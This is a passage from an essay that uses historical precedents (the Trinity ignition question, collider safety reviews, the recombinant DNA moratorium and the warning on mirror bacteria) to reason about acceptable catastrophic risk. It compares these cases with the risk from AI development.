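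Justifying a limit of three in a million requires comparing the loss with the benefit. By the break-even formula, this limit implies that extinction is about 333,000 times as bad as the benefit is good. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so if only their lives count, the bomb had to save about 7,000 people to justify the risk. On that count, anyone who thought it would shorten the war by a week could have accepted a higher limit. If extinction also means the loss of a hundred times as many future people, the bomb had to save about 700,000 people, and if it means the loss of ten thousand times as many, about 70 million, roughly the war's death toll.

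The expected benefit of the bomb also changed while the physicists were working. Compton was weighing the risk against a Nazi victory, but Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942 and surrendered two months before Trinity. The war with Japan was still a reason to continue, but a different one, so a limit on acceptable risk set in 1942 would have needed recalculating.

Compton had no right to accept even a well-chosen limit on everyone's behalf. He directed a laboratory in Chicago, and nearly all the people he would have put at risk had never heard of the project. A president would have had a better claim to decide, at least for Americans, but there seems to be no record that the scientists told one about the risk. In Germany, the question reached Hitler. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run on without limit,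 and got no final answer. Hitler was unhappy at the thought of ruling a "glowing star" but also joked about it, and the Germans abandoned their bomb project for practical reasons.

Wartime secrecy made a public debate impossible, since it would have revealed the project to Germany, but it didn't prevent an independent review by physicists who had no part in designing the bomb. The public got Bethe's explanation in March 1946, before a planned underwater test, but LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

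### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 American physicists exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about six megatons and got about 15, because they had misjudged the lithium in the fuel. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when neutrons hit it. They treated lithium-7, more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But very fast neutrons split lithium-7 too, which produced extra tritium and made the explosion much larger.

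The explosion threw up some ten million tons of pulverised coral, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, and radioactive flakes fell over about 7,000 square miles, landing on inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

An error of this size would have mattered for only one result in LA-602, the lowest safety factor. If nitrogen produced energy 2.5 times faster than assumed, that factor would drop from 1.6 to 0.64 and the reaction could spread, but only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air. A factor of 2.5 makes little difference to that hundred-million-fold shortfall.

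Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had also guarded against an error in the reaction rate by assuming about the highest rate they thought physically possible. Bravo's designers relied on their best estimate of how the lithium would behave. A worst-case calculation is safer than a best estimate, but neither protects against a process that nobody has thought of. Experts overlook such processes far more often than three times in a million, so the chance that a calculation is wrong can be much larger than the risk it gives. Physicists later faced this problem more directly when critics asked whether particle colliders were safe.

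### How far the precedent applies to AI

Teller suggested a specific reaction, and Bethe could test the suggestion by comparing how fast the reaction would produce and lose energy. Nobody can yet do this for the loss of control over a superintelligent system, because there is no agreed mechanism and no equation for it. Trinity is therefore a misleading precedent for expecting the danger from AI to disappear once experts look at it closely. It is an equally misleading example of scientists knowingly taking a serious chance of killing everyone, since those who had studied the question thought the chance was negligible.

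An online thought experiment, *Forestalling atmospheric ignition*, asks whether a scientist on the project who couldn't rule out the catastrophe should have resigned, warned the president, or demanded an immediate halt. In 1942 he could have asked only that nobody test the bomb before finding out whether it would ignite the atmosphere. The work could continue until then, because a half-built bomb couldn't ignite anything. With AI, the danger may begin while developers are still training or testing a system, and they may finish building it before anyone knows whether it is safe.

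The Manhattan Project also differs from AI development in having had a wartime rival. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2022) notes that new technologies such as AI are not weapons, that companies may play a larger part than governments, and that the world is not on the brink of total war. AI companies do compete, and states increasingly do too, but the Manhattan Project is a warning against using a rival as an excuse, because the German bomb its scientists feared was never close to completion.

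AI development is less secret than the Manhattan Project was. Researchers argue about the risks of AI in public, and employees such as Coxon and Hubinger have published their fears, which nobody at Los Alamos could have done. But outsiders still depend on the companies for much of the evidence about systems that are not yet on sale.

The fear of igniting the atmosphere continued after Trinity and throughout the testing programme, Wiescher and Langanke write, as bombs grew from 20 kilotons to many megatons. Bethe thought the bombs of 1946 were safe "by enormous margins" but called a new, detailed study "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb. His rule suits AI well, because AI developers also build a series of increasingly powerful systems. Following it for the bomb took a few physicists and some calculations, but following it for AI might delay the next system for years,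 because nobody knows what to calculate.

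## Particle colliders and very small chances of catastrophe

Before the Trinity test, physicists had to calculate whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Half a century later, physicists who faced a similar question about particle colliders could also draw on evidence from nature, where comparable collisions have occurred for billions of years. They concluded that the chance of catastrophe was at most tiny and probably zero. Anyone who would halt a technology merely because catastrophe is possible has to say whether these colliders should have been halted too.

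### Strangelets on Long Island

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to almost the speed of light and collides them head-on. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) traces the alarm to the July issue of *Scientific American*. A reader named Walter Wagner had written in, worried that RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it might create strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

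*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the revised report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, examines three disasters. A black hole might swallow the Earth. Empty space might be unstable, so that a violent enough collision would tip it into a lower-energy state, and the change would spread through the universe at the speed of light. Or the collider might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks found in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet would attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes a worst case in which the strangelet would turn the whole planet into a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

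Black holes were the easiest to dismiss. Even on deliberately exaggerated assumptions, gravity in a RHIC collision would have only about 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one. Strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, were harder to rule out. They would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk and if strangelets lasted long enough to come to rest, had negative charge and could be made in the collisions. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these conditions unlikely. Strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. The group calculated that, if a typical dangerous strangelet can exist at all, the chance of RHIC ever making one is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

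### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists also wanted evidence that relied less on theories of strange matter. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, some of them heavy nuclei, and they have been striking the Moon, the stars and one another since long before there were colliders. The argument from them goes as follows:

1. Suppose that each collision of a certain kind has a probability p of starting a catastrophe.
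2. If cosmic rays have caused N such collisions where we would have noticed the result, the expected number of catastrophes is N × p.
3. We have seen none, so N × p is probably not much more than 1, and p is not much more than 1/N.
4. A collider that makes n such collisions therefore carries a risk of at most about n/N.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument for the decay of empty space in 1983. Heavy nuclei have collided about 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. RHIC was due to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the risk is at most 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That limit is for iron nuclei. For gold, which is much rarer in cosmic rays, the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

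The argument is weaker for strangelets because their speed matters. RHIC's two beams meet with equal and opposite momentum, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and settle in the surrounding material. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would travel at nearly the speed of light and probably break up before it stopped, which may be the only reason the Moon has survived.

Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the number of lunar collisions by a million. They then calculated limits for several kinds of collision, some at RHIC's energy and some at the lower energy of an older Brookhaven machine.

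| Collisions on the Moon | Effective number | Highest risk from RHIC consistent with the Moon's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence that RHIC is safe when the lunar collisions are more like RHIC's. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because they thought that strangelets were more likely to form at lower energies and that iron was heavy enough to be a fair substitute for gold.

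Dar and colleagues looked instead at the occasional head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which would leave any strangelets they produced moving slowly. A slow strangelet would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy a star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. For RHIC this gives a risk of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

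This limit also has a loophole, because a strangelet that lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second but decayed long before a star could form would be harmless in space and might still be dangerous at RHIC. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes, though he said they didn't affect the theoretical arguments. Jaffe and colleagues thought that all such loopholes required contrived physics. They also pointed out that a loophole in a limit doesn't make the disaster any more likely.

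### What 2 in 100 million allows

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that their limit on the risk does not support this conclusion. At that limit, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, which means a 63% chance of at least one.

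His main objection was to the ten-year figure. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻⁸ by a world population of about 6 billion gives 120, so the limit is consistent with 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Most people are at least as averse to a gamble on a huge loss as to a certain loss of the same expected size, so they should find a risk of 2 in 100 million at least as unacceptable. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But this is an ordinary expected-value calculation, and anyone who rejects it needs another way to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

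The expected loss is much larger if future people count. Kent assumed, crudely, that about 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the billion years the Earth has left, each living for a century. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, and the same limit would allow an expected loss of 2 billion.

Both numbers are limits on the risk, and Kent stressed that such a limit does not estimate the actual risk, which is exactly zero if current theory is right. He objected to physicists presenting the limits as sufficient reassurance by themselves. The first version of the Brookhaven report said that limits as weak as about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The revised version, issued after Kent complained, dropped the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

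Kent later guessed how good physicists could have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. Its survival is therefore very strong evidence against near-certain disaster. But if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be only one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk of that size.

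Kent's calculation leaves out the collider's benefits. He accepted this criticism as partly fair, since basic physics might one day lead to discoveries that save many lives. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner weighed costs against benefits in a 2004 book and, Johnson reports, concluded that RHIC was probably not worth the risk.

### Black holes at CERN

The fear of black holes returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva and was preparing to start in 2008. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined Wilczek's reasons for saying that colliders could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions that show up only at very small distances, gravity might be strong enough at those distances for the LHC to create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate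 at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed that radiation.

CERN commissioned a new safety review from five physicists. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the two main detectors would record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times, and the Sun, which has a much larger surface, about a billion times.

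Speed was again the difficulty, because a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one made at the LHC might stay. Ellis and colleagues argued first that black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped billions of them by now. If they were stable and neutral, white dwarfs and neutron stars would still be dense enough to stop them. Fast-growing black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers can see very old ones. Slow-growing black holes would need billions of years to harm the Earth. In their review, Ellis and colleagues concluded that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger".

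### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report can only give the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote out what this leaves unsaid:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | unsound) × P(unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but we think there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is unsound and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

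| Report's figure | Chance the argument is unsound | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

Making the report's figure smaller doesn't help. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC reviewers, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. Such a number isn't meaningful as the total risk, because nobody can be that confident that the argument behind it is sound.

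A 1 in 1,000 chance that a safety argument is flawed is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a model of biomedical publishing which suggests that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received the scrutiny given to the top ones. The supernova argument by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each adds up to 0.3%. In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the cosmic-ray reasoning. Even if planets were often destroyed, only people on surviving planets could do the calculation, so our own survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

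The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, and the third row of the table shows how much depends on it. Ord and colleagues say their one in a thousand is only an illustration. For the LHC, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the review had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. But a flaw in a safety argument seldom means that the danger is real. A mistake in counting supernovae, for example, wouldn't make strangelets exist or give them a negative charge. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for the gap they had found, they got a limit of 10⁻¹² a year, lower than that of Dar and colleagues.

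Independent arguments reduce the problem, because if two of them each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The fallback arguments in the LHC review work roughly this way. However, Kent warned in the case of RHIC that the cosmic-ray limits rely on some of the same theory as the arguments they are meant to back up.

### Pascal's wager in reverse

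No argument is certain to be sound, so the second half of the formula is never zero, for colliders or anything else. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, and the possibility reading of the argument from acknowledged risk would in fact forbid that.

That reading has the same structure as Pascal's wager. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God however unlikely it is that he exists, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss from believing. The traditional reply is that we can also imagine a god who rewards only unbelievers, and a tiny chance of that infinite reward supports not believing.

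Manson makes the same reply to the possibility reading, which he calls the "catastrophe principle". If we can imagine an activity causing a catastrophe, we can also imagine a catastrophe caused by halting it. Halting the LHC, for example, might prevent a discovery that humanity will one day need in order to survive. Nobody can rule this out, so the principle requires us both to halt the collider and not to halt it.

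A defender of the rule might answer that the two stories are not equally believable. Physicists could list the conditions for a strangelet disaster and test some of them, whereas the missing discovery is only speculation. This is a good answer, but it depends on how likely each story is, and the rule was supposed to work whatever the probability.

Manson's objection defeats the rule but doesn't show that the collider should run. Ord and colleagues say that dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as *not* dropping it, so the expected losses balance. There is no reason to expect an exact balance for a collider. If running it had a 10⁻¹² chance of causing extinction and halting it had a 10⁻¹³ chance, the difference might still matter with billions of lives at stake. But nobody can estimate such chances well enough to know which is larger.

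Pascal's mugging is a newer version of the problem that doesn't require infinite stakes. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says he will use secret powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you find this too improbable to worry about, he raises the number of victims until the expected loss exceeds the value of your wallet. Kent's sum for future lives can be inflated in a similar way. He left out people who might one day live on other planets, and including them could multiply the loss many times over. Whether a risk seems acceptable can therefore depend on how many future people one assumes. Price replies that the mugging objection to his "big bang, low bar" principle isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

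### Ignoring risks below a threshold

The usual defence against Pascal's mugging is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which we treat a risk as zero. Such a threshold would also keep a rule against possible catastrophes from forbidding everything, but it is hard to decide where to set it.

| Proposed limit on the risk of extinction | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶, once | Compton's reported limit for the atomic bomb |
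| 10⁻⁹ a year | The "asteroid test" |
| 10⁻¹⁵ a year | British rules on nuclear waste, scaled up by Kent |
| 10⁻²² a year | The same, counting future generations |

The asteroid test, which people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed, accepts an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could hardly excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. He derived his own stricter limit from a rule that operators of waste sites must keep reducing the risk of accidents that would typically kill about five people until it is below one in a million a year. In a population of 6 billion, an extinction risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year gives the same number of expected deaths.

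The limit that Dar and colleagues calculated for RHIC, 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years, would meet Compton's standard, narrowly fail the asteroid test and fail Kent's test by a factor of about two million. Kent proposed his numbers as standards for acceptable risk and didn't claim that smaller risks amount to nothing. But a de minimis threshold would have to come from the same sort of reasoning, which could produce almost any number.

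Thresholds also fail when small risks add up. Suppose we ignore any risk below one in a billion. Ten years of running RHIC, at the upper bound of 2 in 100 million, would exceed that threshold, but a single day would carry a risk of only about 5 in a trillion. A laboratory that asked for permission one day at a time would always get it. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total risk, and someone has to decide which activities to add together.

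Another approach is to ask for a credible mechanism instead of a number. Dropping a pencil fails this test because nobody can describe how it would end the world. Strangelets pass it, or come close. Critics of the LHC also warned of a "bosenova", an explosion of the liquid helium that cools its magnets. Johnson traces the idea almost entirely to one blogger. Two CERN physicists answered that experimenters had seen the effect only in rubidium, which is too different from helium.

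Asking for a mechanism gives people something to investigate, which a bare possibility doesn't. But it protects us only from dangers somebody has already thought of, and opinions about what is credible can change quickly. In 1999 Wilczek didn't find it credible that RHIC could make black holes, but within a few years physicists were publishing papers on how the LHC might make them.

### The lawsuits

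Several people asked courts to stop the LHC. A Swiss court dismissed one case because CERN has immunity under its treaty with Switzerland. A plaintiff in Germany tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to prevent the collider from running at full power. She lost, and in early 2009 her appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights turned down a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

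Walter Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC controversy, and Luis Sancho brought the case that went furthest, suing several US federal agencies and CERN in Hawaii. They argued that the US government had helped to pay for the LHC and so had to prepare an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) because the American contribution was too small a part of the project to bring it under the environmental law. According to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed a brief for physicists opposed to the suit, the United States had provided only 10% of the money. Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics.

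In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that Wagner had no right to sue. He needed to show a "credible threat of harm" but had alleged, at most, "potential adverse consequences". The court said that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. Symmetry's *lhc lawsuit dismissed by us court* (2010) reports a second ground, that the US government did not control the collider and was the wrong party to sue.

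None of these courts decided whether the LHC was safe, but Johnson considers what might have happened if one had. Under one American standard, a judge may halt an activity until trial if the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and would suffer far more from a wrong decision than the defendant would. The destruction of the Earth is worse than any delay to physics research, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions were serious, and no judge could check the physics.

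Johnson also found a precedent whose wording fits the possibility reading. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal mine whose owners planned to remove the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The appeals court said that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". But the trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, even probably, slip. The mechanism was well understood, and the doubt was about whether a landslide would hit a passing train.

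### Why 10% is different

A 10% risk is five million times the limit that Dar and colleagues set for RHIC and far above every threshold in the table. Manson's objection is also much weaker at this level. Anyone can imagine a one-in-a-trillion catastrophe caused by halting a technology, but to cancel out a 10% risk, the halt would need to carry a comparable risk. Someone might argue that halting AI does, for example by starting a war between great powers, but they would need evidence for that claim.

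Doubt about an argument can make a one-in-a-billion risk estimate a thousand times larger, but it usually lowers a high estimate such as Hubinger's 10%. If there is an even chance that Hubinger's reasoning is worthless, and the true risk would then be 0.1%, the overall estimate falls to about 5%. That is still five times the 1% limit in the earlier break-even example.

The collider figures have a great advantage over the AI figures because physicists derived them from past events, such as the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray strikes. Critics could check each step, and some found mistakes. Nobody can check an estimate of 10% for AI in this way, because there is no similar record for superintelligent machines. The estimate is therefore much easier to dispute than the limits for RHIC, but AI developers also have no comparable evidence with which to reassure anyone.

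## Scientists who halted their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

The physicists who built the colliders investigated the danger and carried on, but biologists have twice come closer to following the argument from acknowledged risk. In 1974, molecular biologists postponed some of their own experiments because they feared creating new diseases. In 2024, a group that included scientists who had been working towards bacteria made of mirror-image molecules concluded that nobody should make them.

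### The experiment Berg gave up

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, and other biologists asked Berg what would happen if his altered bacteria escaped and gave people cancer. He couldn't rule it out, and he dropped the plan.

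By 1973 such experiments had become much easier. Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco had shown how to carry foreign DNA into *E. coli* on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another. Other laboratories wrote to ask for plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier, and he was "really shocked".

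The National Academy of Sciences, which worried biologists had asked to look into the hazards, made Berg chairman of a committee. Its eleven members published their conclusions as a letter to *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

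1. Building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria didn't already have. This included new combinations of resistance unknown in nature.
2. Joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They asked only for care with a third type of experiment, putting animal DNA into bacteria, which "should not be undertaken lightly", and asked for no limits on other research in the field.

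Cohen and Boyer both signed, as did James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The signatories conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their colleagues would have to postpone, or possibly abandon, some worthwhile research. They gave no probability, but their request still depended on the risk, because the deferral was to last only until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. In the earlier example of a moratorium that reveals whether a technology is dangerous, waiting was better unless the delay sacrificed about half of the technology's benefit. Postponing two types of experiment for some months sacrificed far less than that. The harm the signatories feared, more cancer and infections that doctors couldn't treat, was also well short of human extinction.

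Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone nonetheless observed it, and calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

### Asilomar and the rules that replaced the halt

About 150 scientists from around the world, along with some lawyers, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They had very little new evidence about the danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in their report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, that biologists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and even less about whether recombinant DNA would help them do so. The participants nevertheless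 agreed that most of the work should go ahead. They relied on the second of the two conditions in the 1974 letter, a way to stop the molecules spreading.

They matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk. Some of the containment was physical, such as air locks and filters, but the more important part was biological. Experimenters would use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. The organisers expected this to make some experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

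| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Putting DNA from most cold-blooded animals into bacteria | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
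| High | Work that might create a severe danger to the public | Air locks, showers, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Most of the virus experiments that scientists had deferred could now go ahead under moderate containment. Scientists could also extend the antibiotic resistance of disease-causing bacteria under moderate or high containment. The participants kept experiments with toxin genes on the deferred list and added experiments that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, as well as those that grew more than ten litres of bacteria that might make something harmful.

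In one respect the new rules were stricter than the moratorium. In 1974 Berg's committee had asked only for caution with mammalian DNA, so a careful biologist could still put it into ordinary *E. coli*. After Asilomar, that experiment had to wait for weakened bacteria, which other scientists were still developing.

### How the rules relaxed, and what they cost

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines modeled on the Asilomar scheme. Scientists who wanted NIH money had to follow them. Companies didn't have to, though most said they would.

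Evidence over the next few years was reassuring. In 1977 infectious disease specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not make the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* cause an epidemic. The strain had lived in laboratories for decades and was bad at colonising the gut. NIH scientists also did an experiment similar to the one Berg had given up, putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*. They reported in 1979 that live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect mice that swallowed them or were injected with them. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from them.

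Watson had turned against the moratorium long before then. At Asilomar he argued for simply ending it, and by 1977 he was saying publicly that he had been wrong to sign the letter, because there had never been any evidence of danger. Berg defended the moratorium. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident, but he still thought scientists had gained the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves.

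A precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be imaginary, so a safe outcome doesn't prove Watson right. His better argument is that the alarm hindered research more than the scientists who raised it intended. The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered two types of experiment, but the publicity brought in politicians. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT from July 1976 until February 1977, and members of Congress introduced a series of bills to regulate the field, none of which passed.

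The race to make human insulin gives some idea of how much the rules set back medicine. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to use the natural human gene, so in 1978 it had to take its work to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England, where the experiment failed because a sample was contaminated. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the strictest rules by assembling its gene from chemicals. It had bacteria making human insulin by the late summer of 1978, and the drug went on sale in the United States in 1982. The rules hindered Gilbert, but they can't have delayed human insulin for long, and diabetics already had insulin from pigs and cattle.

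The first halt therefore looks like a modest mistake at worst. It would look much worse if the NIH had made its guidelines impossible to revise. The organisers at Asilomar had called their risk ratings "interim assignments" and recommended regular reviews.

### Why mirror bacteria might spread unchecked

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one, building their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. It would behave like an ordinary bacterium if it had suitable food, but its molecules would fit badly with those of all other life.

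For years, the main attraction of mirror life was its isolation from natural life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the 2012 book *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented it as a self-contained system that would not affect natural life. Factories could have used mirror microbes that no virus could infect. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, and that Chinese and European agencies funded related work.

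In December 2024, Church and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that the same property could make mirror bacteria extremely dangerous. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) gave two main reasons.

The first is about immunity. Bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. It has to recognise molecules by their shape, much as a glove fits only one hand. It also cuts up foreign proteins and displays the pieces to the cells that organise a response. In experiments, mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore keep multiplying inside a person. Animals and plants also depend on recognising shapes, so it might infect a very wide range of species without being adapted to any of them.

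The second is about natural enemies. Viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on it. Some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, so Adamala and colleagues think the bacterium would find enough to eat in many places. It would have trouble with other foods, but having fewer enemies might more than make up for that.

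The scientists could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Doctors might protect some patients with mirror-image drugs, and farmers might grow resistant crops, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

### What the signatories asked for

The 38 signatories came from nine countries, according to The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*. They included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and people who build cells. Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* notes that two were Nobel laureates and that Katarzyna Adamala, the first author, had herself worked towards mirror cells. Most of the signatories initially doubted that the risk was serious. By the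 earlier reasoning about how much weight to give a warning, their testimony is fairly strong. Adamala had a professional interest in finding mirror cells safe and gained nothing obvious by abandoning them.

The signatories recommended that nobody try to create a mirror organism and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins complete enough to build a cell. They asked for no new limits on making individual mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than natural ones and may make good drugs. They wanted most research on ordinary synthetic cells to continue.

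The scientists' proposed halt on mirror life follows a strong precautionary principle. It would last "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to build it. The scientists also rejected biological containment, the solution that ended the earlier moratorium on recombinant DNA. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria that depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and someone else could deliberately remove it once the bacteria existed.

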